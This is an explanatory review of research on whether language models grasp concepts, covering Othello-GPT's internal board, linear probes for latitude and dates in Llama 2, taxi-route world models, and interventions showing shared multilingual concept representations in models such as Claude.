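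In game theory, *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a problem in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30 per cent of the time but almost never carried it out. The newer GPT-5-mini carried it out in up to 25.9 per cent of cases, and under one set of instructions it carried out the strategy as often as it described it. Both models were also poor at describing the strategy, so their poor play was only partly a failure to apply what they could state.

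Models also sometimes write out a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the knowing-doing gap and notes that a simple remedy is to have the model write the algorithm as a program and let a computer run it. When the program works, the model's description must have been accurate and complete enough to solve the problem. The original failure was in carrying out the steps, as when a person who knows long division loses track of a digit.

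Newer models look less capable when tested on definitions themselves. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words. They asked models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each definition was correct. Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct definitions and rejected 63.0 per cent of the faulty ones. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning rejected 96.2 per cent of the faulty ones, but it rejected nearly everything, including 83.7 per cent of the correct ones. With both kinds of definition weighted equally, the models' accuracy ranged from about 56 to 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

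These scores partly reflect disagreement about how exact a definition has to be. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues deleted those last four words, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted the shortened version while explaining that the spare takes over when the primary element fails. The model had supplied the missing condition from its own knowledge. Missing the deletion was a proofreading error, but it is hardly a sign that the model doesn't understand standby redundancy.

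### What a stored definition could achieve

The potemkin study most directly tests the sceptical hypothesis that a model has memorised definitions and nothing else. Such a model would have to guess whether a poem was a haiku, and would be right half the time. The seven models were right about 72.5 per cent of the time.

How the models performed when generating examples is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. For each literary prompt, the researchers picked a theme, a rule of form and a required word at random from three lists of 20, giving 8,000 combinations per concept. A system that could only look things up would rarely find a stored example of asyndeton, the omission of conjunctions, that also met all three conditions. The models succeeded in about 60 per cent of the literary tasks, although each model had only one attempt per concept.

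Doing better than stored definitions is much easier than doing better than the whole corpus, which also contains haiku labelled as haiku and discussions of people who fell for the sunk cost fallacy. A program that counted words in such passages might do better than chance at classification, but Mancoridis and colleagues report no corpus baseline of this kind. The 72.5 per cent score therefore rules out the possibility that the models have only definitions, but not that they rely on shallow cues. Such cues would also fit the models' unreliability, since they work on typical examples and fail on unusual ones. A model with a firm grasp of these concepts should have made fewer mistakes on yes-or-no questions, unless many of the questions were unclear. Only a human score on the same questions could settle how many were unclear.

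## Maps and game boards recovered from sequences of symbols

To find out whether models work out the structure behind their training sequences, researchers have trained small models on lists of moves in a game or turns on a taxi ride, then looked inside them for the board or the street map. A printed collection of such lists contains no board or map, although a reader who knew the rules could draw them. There is less room for dispute about the color of a disc on an Othello board, or whether a street leads north from an intersection, than about whether a Reddit post shows naive cynicism.

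### Othello from lists of moves

Othello has an eight-by-eight board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and the player then flips the trapped discs. One move can change colours all over the board. A transcript records only where each new disc went, such as C5 or D6, so a reader has to reconstruct the position from the beginning of the game to know which moves are legal.

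In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model called Othello-GPT to continue transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The researchers gave it no rules and no information about which squares are next to each other. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, another from about 140,000 championship games.

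In games outside the training set, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the second version and 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising whole games cannot explain the trained versions' low error rates. When Li and colleagues removed every random game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new version on the rest, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

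They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the 512 numbers in the model's representation. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has another layer of computation between input and output. The table gives the lowest error rate at any of the model's eight layers.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
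|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A powerful probe might compute the board from whatever information about the moves the network retains. The untrained model serves as a control. An equally powerful nonlinear probe still got a quarter of that model's squares wrong, so most of the improvement must come from the model's training.

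To check that the model uses this internal board, Li and colleagues changed it. They took a position in which E6, for example, held a white disc, and adjusted the representation *x* until the probe read E6 as black:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *B*′ is the board with the changed disc, *L* measures how far apart the two are, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the change at every later layer, because those layers also use earlier, unchanged representations and could restore the disc's old colour.

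If the model uses the board, its predicted moves should now be the legal ones for *B*′. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The model's original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the changed boards. In another 1,000 cases, the changed board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors. These cases are the experiment's best evidence that the model uses the board, because it could not have found the right moves by remembering games.

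Li and colleagues inferred from the poor results of linear probes that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. The probes did poorly because of how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board if it sorts discs into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each in these terms.

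The first linear probes did so badly because recovering a disc's colour requires multiplication. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, with +1 for black. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the colour even from a model that represents both perfectly.

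The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned very similar board features, with accuracies of up to 99 per cent in what the paper calls unsupervised grounding.

### A linear probe for latitude

Othello-GPT was not trained on any English text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map in Llama 2, a family of text-only models that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. They collected the names, latitudes and longitudes of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.

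They ran each name through the model and recorded its representation at the last token, which has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model and 8,192 in the largest. These lists form the rows of a table *A*, with one row for each place. The true latitudes and longitudes form a two-column table *Y*. The probe is a table of weights *W*, chosen to make *AW* as close to *Y* as possible without making the weights too large:

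*Ŵ* = argmin ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖² = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the strength of this penalty, λ, by leaving out one training place at a time and testing how well a probe fitted with each candidate value predicted the missing place.

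An invented example with one number per city, *a*, shows the calculation. The probe trains on Oslo, Cairo and Quito, whose average latitude is 30°, so it predicts 30 + *wa*. With λ = 1, the formula gives

*w* = (2 × 30 + 1 × 0 + (−3) × (−30)) / (2² + 1² + 3² + 1) = 150/15 = 10.

| City | Use | *a* | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | training | 2 | 60 | 50 |
| Cairo | training | 1 | 30 | 40 |
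| Quito | training | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Prague | held out | 1.6 | 50 | 46 |
| Caracas | held out | −1.2 | 10 | 18 |

Only the held-out cities count towards the score, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training cities by memorising them. The usual measure of fit, *R*², compares the squared errors with those of a guess that gives every held-out city their average latitude, which is also 30° here:

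*R*² = 1 − (4² + 8²)/(20² + 20²) = 1 − 80/800 = 0.9.

A perfect probe scores 1. One that does no better than the average scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

Gurnee and Tegmark did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates. The table gives *R*² on held-out items for the smallest and largest models.

| Items | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
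|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Newspaper headlines, publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

A nonlinear probe raised the 70B model's worldwide score only to 0.926, so a linear one already reads nearly everything that either can find.

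Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model represents only which country a place is in, the probe can learn a latitude and longitude for each country during training and assign them to every place there. They therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in that country, they measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents position, and accept that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

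They also intervened on a single neuron in the 7B model that varies with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a sentence saying that a work was written in "19", with the rest of the year missing, and set the neuron to a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted in each of their three examples, one song, one film and one book.

### The map in the word counts

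Researchers recovered maps from text long before large language models existed. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, which makes static word vectors by counting which words occur in the same passages. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth. Recovering a map from a language model is therefore not enough to distinguish the model from its corpus.

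Gurnee and Tegmark replied that this work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, but they did not test static vectors on their own 39,585 places. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did, using the same kind of probe and the same split between training and test places. The simplest baseline averages the static vectors of the words in a place's name. A stronger one uses a vector for each Wikipedia article, so places with the same name have different vectors. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have an article vector.

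| Source of the vectors | *R*², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the name, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

About half the variation in latitude and longitude can thus be recovered without a language model. Barenholtz looked for the words responsible. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", the names of western places to those of the American universities "ucla" and "purdue", and the names of southern places to that of "dengue".

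*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such maps. If the rate at which two words occur together depends on how far apart the things they name are in space or time, then under certain conditions a linear probe can read those positions from the word vectors. The vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order even when all counts of one month's name occurring near another's in Wikipedia were removed, because the use of other words also varies with the season.

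The last column of Barenholtz's table matters more than the first. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than Llama 2. A high *R*² on places worldwide therefore mostly measures knowledge of countries. Within a country, where a map should be most useful, Llama 2's predictions are only loosely related to the true positions. For years of death, knowing the century is enough to score nearly 1, and within centuries no model's predictions correlated more than slightly with the true dates.

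Barenholtz's version of the holdout test was also harsher, because it left a whole continent out of the training data. Predictions from every set of vectors were worse than guessing the average. For places in the Americas, the Llama 2 probe had a median error of 152 degrees of longitude, most of the way to the other side of the world.

These controls remove much but not all of the original case. Llama 2's median error is still less than a third of that of the article vectors, even though they have the advantages of coming with the correct place already identified and of coming from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. The model also contains some finer geography than the ordinary probe picks up. When Barenholtz removed from Llama 2's representations everything that a place's country could predict, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and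 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. Barenholtz points out that the remainder could still come from richer word associations, since averaged vectors ignore word order and give each word a single meaning.

Even if a map recovered from the model fit better than one recovered from word counts, that would not show that the model uses it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) adopt a requirement from recent philosophical work that an internal feature must help cause the relevant behaviour and help explain why that behaviour succeeds. Othello-GPT's board meets this requirement. Llama 2's neuron for dates goes a small way towards meeting it, but the probe's map of the world has passed no comparable test.

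### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model that has learned a structure should also be able to use it in situations that were rare in training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a taxi's starting point and destination, then its turns as compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks.

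All three did excellently on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model has recovered the map or board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

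They therefore devised a stricter test, called compression. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination can continue in all the same ways, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. In another test, they forced the models off their chosen routes by replacing some turns with randomly chosen legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
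|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from the random-route model's directions. Their program used real streets where possible and added new ones only when a route required them. The map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors do not easily explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

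In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-route model's internal representations and came to a different conclusion. They computed an average representation for each intersection, then identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the model's current representation. This method was right at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. A probe given the next turn and the model's representation during a ride could also identify, in 89 per cent of cases, the intersection the taxi would reach.

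The model also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues started with a simulated taxi one turn from its destination. They subtracted the pattern for its current intersection from the model's representation and added the pattern for another intersection, from which the destination lay in a different direction. In 200 cases, the model gave the correct turn for the new position 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

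The model navigates badly despite having a good map because its patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the space available to them. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model then picks a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happens most on long rides, when the destination is still far away. The rides used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, success on detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

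They showed that bad directions don't prove that a model has a bad map, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after the repair. They also concentrated on the best of the three models. When they applied the same measures to the other two, only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1 per cent in the varying-traffic model reached the 90 per cent standard, although Vafa and colleagues' own probe had identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in both. The original conclusion largely holds for those two models, even though one of them found the shortest route almost every time.

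Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, which makes many mix-ups harmless. They note that a 2025 study by Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan found this kind of grouping in sequence models and viewed it more critically. In that study, a model trained on planetary orbits did not apply Newton's law of gravity when the researchers adapted it to a task that depended on the law. The model may never have needed the law to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler described them accurately decades before Newton explained them, and a model that had learned their shapes could also describe them without the law.

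### From moves to prose

Vafa and colleagues also applied their stricter tests to Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly after forced detours, but the one trained on championship games failed most of the tests. The two had looked similar on the earlier probes and error rates. In both Othello and Manhattan, the models trained on random sequences recovered more of the structure than those trained on purposeful ones. This may be a bad sign for models trained on prose, which people write for a purpose. But the random data sets were also much larger, with 91 million random routes against 2.9 million shortest ones, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference comes from randomness and how much from quantity.

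The Othello results are also hard to transfer to prose because a list of moves never describes the board, whereas a web corpus is full of sentences about which country a city is in and what lies north of it, and Wikipedia articles often give a place's coordinates. The map in Llama 2 therefore represents geography that the corpus already describes. Part of the map may summarize what people wrote, which would be more than a list of their sentences but less than what Othello-GPT achieved.

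Direct tests of models trained on prose are scarcer. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave the models pairs of clue lists that left the same arrangements possible, and asked which further clues would be consistent with each list. A model that kept track of the possible arrangements would treat the two lists alike, but GPT-4 scored 0.21 on compression, which measures this, and the highest score of any model was 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

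The taxi study is a reason for caution about such scores. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The random-route model failed the compression test on 94 of these pairs, yet in all 94 its representations identified the right intersection at the end of both routes. GPT-4 may likewise have represented the possible seatings and then misused them, but outside researchers cannot check because OpenAI has not released its weights. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lepori and colleagues in which language models formed representations from their prompts and then sometimes failed to use them.

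The corresponding experiment is feasible for the map in Llama 2, because the model's weights are public. Gurnee and Tegmark did part of this by switching off a neuron whose activation varies with location, which made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in sentences about the continent's highest mountain or oldest cities. A stronger test would shift the representation of Madrid north along the probe's latitude direction, without mentioning a move in the prompt, and then ask the model about the city's winter daylight, climate and distance from Oslo. If the answers all changed as they would for a more northerly city, the evidence for the map would be about as strong as the evidence for Othello-GPT's board.

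## One internal concept behind words in several languages

An English dictionary defines "small", a French one defines "petit", and a bilingual dictionary lists the two words side by side. A bilingual person has a single idea of smallness that goes with both words. A model that has learned English, French and Chinese might hold separate patterns for each language's words and a table of equivalents between them, or it might have one representation of smallness for all three. Researchers have investigated this using interventions, which also gave the best evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally.

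### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. In one case, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A table with three entries could supply the right answers, so they wanted to know how the model reached them.

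A model's neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million substitute units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. Some features respond to a particular word, and others to something more general, such as any reference to the state of Texas.

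Tracing measures how much each feature contributes to later ones on a given prompt. If feature *s* has activity *a* and a connection of strength *w* to feature *t*, its contribution is

*A* = *a* × *w*.

A program calculates these contributions and discards the unimportant ones. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings to make a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram runs from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

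The diagrams for the opposite of "small" were much alike in the three languages, which Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes as similar circuits for the same prompt. The shared features, such as those for smallness and for opposites, were mostly in the middle layers. Features specific to one language were mostly near the input, where the model reads the words, and near the output, where it produces one.

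Lindsey and colleagues then exchanged one part of the process at a time.

| Part exchanged | Change | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | opposite → synonym | a synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Concept | small → hot | the opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | one language → another | the opposite of "small", in the new language |

According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, some swaps required setting features to about four times their usual activity. Even so, the results are hard to explain if the model keeps a separate list of opposites for each language, because replacing "small" with "hot" in a part of the network shared by all three languages should then not produce the right word in each.

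Later work on other models supports the division between language and meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models share representations across languages, and that intervening on a small set of features in the final layers changes the output language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* examines why models sometimes switch language mid-answer, and finds one process that maintains the intended language and another that represents meaning.

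### Tracing an approximate copy

The diagrams describe the substitute network, which is an approximation of Claude. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), measured how good such approximations are on a small model with 18 layers. The largest substitute network predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test passages. The researchers had chosen passages that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence, since easy ones would have raised the score. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. But two networks can produce the same output in different ways, and the method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step.

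This objection is serious for the diagrams but weaker for the table of exchanges, because the researchers made those changes in Claude itself and settled on the labels before measuring any effects. When they replaced Texas with California in the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento", as the diagram predicted. That result would be very unlikely if the diagram had nothing to do with how Claude works.

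Selection bias in the examples is harder to rule out. Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and don't claim that the cases are typical.

### An average over five languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied representations from one prompt to another inside Llama 2 7B, a text-only model, without needing a substitute network. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a word to translate. In one pair, the word to translate was the German for "book", into Italian, in the source prompt, and the French for "lemon", into Chinese, in the target prompt. They copied the representation at the end of the source prompt, after one of the model's 32 layers, to the same place in the target prompt.

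| Layer at which they copied | Model's most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle row, the copy has changed the language of the answer without changing the concept. The model evidently settles on an output language first and brings in the concept a few layers later. (Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so the sequence depends on the task.)

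This result does not yet show that the concept is free of language. The model might have a German representation of a book, a Russian one and so on, with a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues devised a test in which the two possibilities predict different results. Suppose that the representation of a word is the sum of a part *c* for the concept and a part *l* for the language. The average over five languages is then

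*c* + (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + *l*₃ + *l*₄ + *l*₅)/5,

which still contains the whole of *c*. If concept and language are inseparable, the average is a mixture of five different things, and the model should translate it badly.

They averaged the representations of "book" from prompts that gave the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the result in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book" and gave it a higher probability than when the representation came from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. Other models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, also translated better from the average than from a single prompt's representation.

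One of the five source prompts contained the Chinese word itself, which may explain part of the improvement. It cannot explain all of the transfer, because a single German-to-Italian prompt also made the model produce "book" in Chinese. In a second task, the researchers put averaged representations into prompts that asked for a definition, and the model wrote one. For the English definitions, none of the source words was English, which avoids the problem. The definitions were at least as similar to entries in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, as those the model wrote when it was given the word.

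The same kind of representation thus worked for both translating and defining words, and it still worked when the language changed. This nearly meets the requirements for representing a concept, but only for simple concepts, most of which can be drawn.

### What aligned word vectors can do

A program could do much of this with static word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that the vectors of two languages are arranged similarly enough for a simple transformation to map one set onto the other. A program can fit this transformation to a list of known English-French translations, much as researchers fit a linear probe for latitude, with French vectors in place of map positions. To translate another English word, it applies the transformation to the word's vector and finds the nearest French vector. A later method by Conneau and colleagues does not need the list.

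With vectors aligned in this way, the program could translate single words. It could average the vectors for "book" in five languages, which would cancel some of the errors peculiar to each language. Given a dictionary, it could print the definition of the nearest word, and given a list of English antonyms, it could find the opposite of "small" in French or Chinese. Dumas and colleagues compare the model's definitions with those it writes from ordinary prompts, but not with the program's output, so it is unclear how far the model surpasses this corpus baseline on single words.

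The baseline uses static vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, so a collection of them cannot record who did what to whom. To show that a model shares more than word meanings across different forms, an experiment has to use meanings that depend on how words are combined.

### Sums, code and colours

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, arithmetic, computer code, images or sound. The name comes from a theory that one region of the brain combines information from the senses.

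Wu and colleagues first compared four models' representations of 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In all four, a sentence was closer to its translation than to unrelated Chinese sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Aligned word vectors could produce that result. The researchers then paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal record of who sold what to whom, and with a false record in which the two names were swapped. Both records contain the same words, so word vectors alone, without information about the words' arrangement, would do no better than chance. The models' representations were nevertheless closer to the true record, except in BLOOM, the weakest of the four, which hardly beat chance.

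Wu and colleagues tested whether the models use this shared space by intervening on it with English words while the models processed other input.

| Input | Intervention | Cases | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums such as 4=1+3 | from "three" towards "two" | 846 | over 90% |
| Python code, range(5) | from "end" towards "start" | 159 | 67% |
| Image with two colours | from one colour word to a third | 48 | over 80% |

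In the first row, the intervention counted as a success only if the model wrote 2 in place of the 3 and then added "+1", so that the line read 4=1+2+1 and the sum was still correct. In the second, the function calls range(5) and range(0, 5) list the same whole numbers. Pushing the model towards "start" made it write out the starting number, although the word "start" appears in neither version. In the third, the model had to name the new colour and still get the other one right, which it would not have done if the intervention had only made it repeat a colour word.

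Wu and colleagues also steered Llama 3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts to be more positive or more negative, using the difference between "Good" and "Bad". English words worked about as well as words in the language of the text. Aligned word vectors might explain this, because the step from "Bad" to "Good" may run in much the same direction as the step from "Malo" to "Bueno". Wu and colleagues recognised this, so they took the difference from the model's middle layers instead of its word vectors. This makes the explanation less likely, but two single words are still a weak test of anything beyond word meaning, and the repaired sums are better evidence.

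### Whether the shared space is English

All these interventions used English words, and they may have worked because the models translate everything into English first. Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that when Llama 2 translates the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers favour the English word "flower" before the final layers switch to Chinese. Like Schrader and colleagues in their study of lists, they ranked possible words at each layer using the logit lens, a method that applies the model's last step early. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary prose. As Llama 3 read 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, its representations from layer 17 almost to the end were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word.

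The pivot language need not be English. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, had no clear pivot language. Its middle layers were usually nearest to symbols with no obvious meaning, yet it still placed sentences near their translations. A model therefore does not seem to need a pivot language to share concepts across languages, though BLOOM's results show only similarity, and BLOOM also did worst of the models with the exchanged names.

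The logit lens also exaggerates the role of English, because it maps every representation to tokens from the model's vocabulary. Even a representation that belongs to no language comes out as a word, and in a model trained mainly on English, that word is likely to be English. An English word in the output may therefore reflect either a representation of that word or a concept that lies near it.

A better test would use a concept for which English has no single word. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature from being alone in the woods, but did not test it. If its representation transferred from German to Chinese as well as the representation of "book" does, English would be a poor explanation for the transfer.

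Bias towards one language causes practical problems in any case. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that a model can answer a multi-step question in English and fail on the same question in another language. So a model may share concepts across languages but, in some of those languages, be unable to use everything it has learned about them.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

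Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated the test with opposites on a newer Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小, "small". It answered 大, "big", and its middle layers contained representations of the English words "big" and "bigger". When the researchers replaced these with representations of "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长, "long".

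They found these representations with a refinement of the logit lens that they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the representation *h* affects the final layer, now or later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(layer).

*J*, combined with the model's last step, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction. Moving a representation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token. To exchange France for China, the researchers measure how far the representation extends in each country's direction, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the representation unchanged.

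To test whether one representation serves many tasks, researchers gave the model prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and replaced its representation of France with that of China in each. If the model uses the same representation for all three, the exchange should change every answer to the one for China, and it did. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category, such exchanges produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. In many of the failures, the original concept was only faintly present in the part of the representation that the lens can detect. The lens also covers only words that form a single token.

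Gurnee and colleagues found the directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing the directions should change its words. Their effect on steps the model doesn't write out is more informative. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model represented "spider" in its middle layers without writing the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Such replacements succeeded in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions. The article *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model, which matters because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's weights.

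Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace, a term from a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss a closely related question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

### Similar representations that do nothing

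An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why interventions are stronger evidence than similarity. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its representations. The model then answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had detected "Spanish" about as often during this task as during the others, so the representation was present, but the model was not using it to write Spanish.

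Comparing representations alone would not have revealed this, because measures of similarity usually take in the whole representation, most of which may be irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of concepts into the part the lens detects and the rest, and found that the first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. When they asked the model to think of something and name it, exchanging that part put the new concept among its top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they exchanged the rest.

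The corpus alone can also make vectors similar. Words for the same thing appear in similar contexts in every language, so their vectors would be somewhat similar even if the model never used that similarity. If an intervention changes the answer in a way that the inserted word alone would not supply, as with the "+1" or the six legs, it shows that the model does use it.

### Three languages and no lemon

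A concept can be independent of any one language without being connected to anything outside language. Suppose that Harnad's reader, who could not learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, also receives a Korean dictionary and a table that matches their entries. She can now tell which words mean the same thing, but she still doesn't know what any of them means.

The representations of "lemon" and "citron" may converge in a model because people who speak different languages live in the same world, where lemons are sour. But the corpus also contains translated books, bilingual web pages and word lists, from which a model could learn that the words correspond without learning anything about lemons. The experiments on translation do not distinguish between these explanations.

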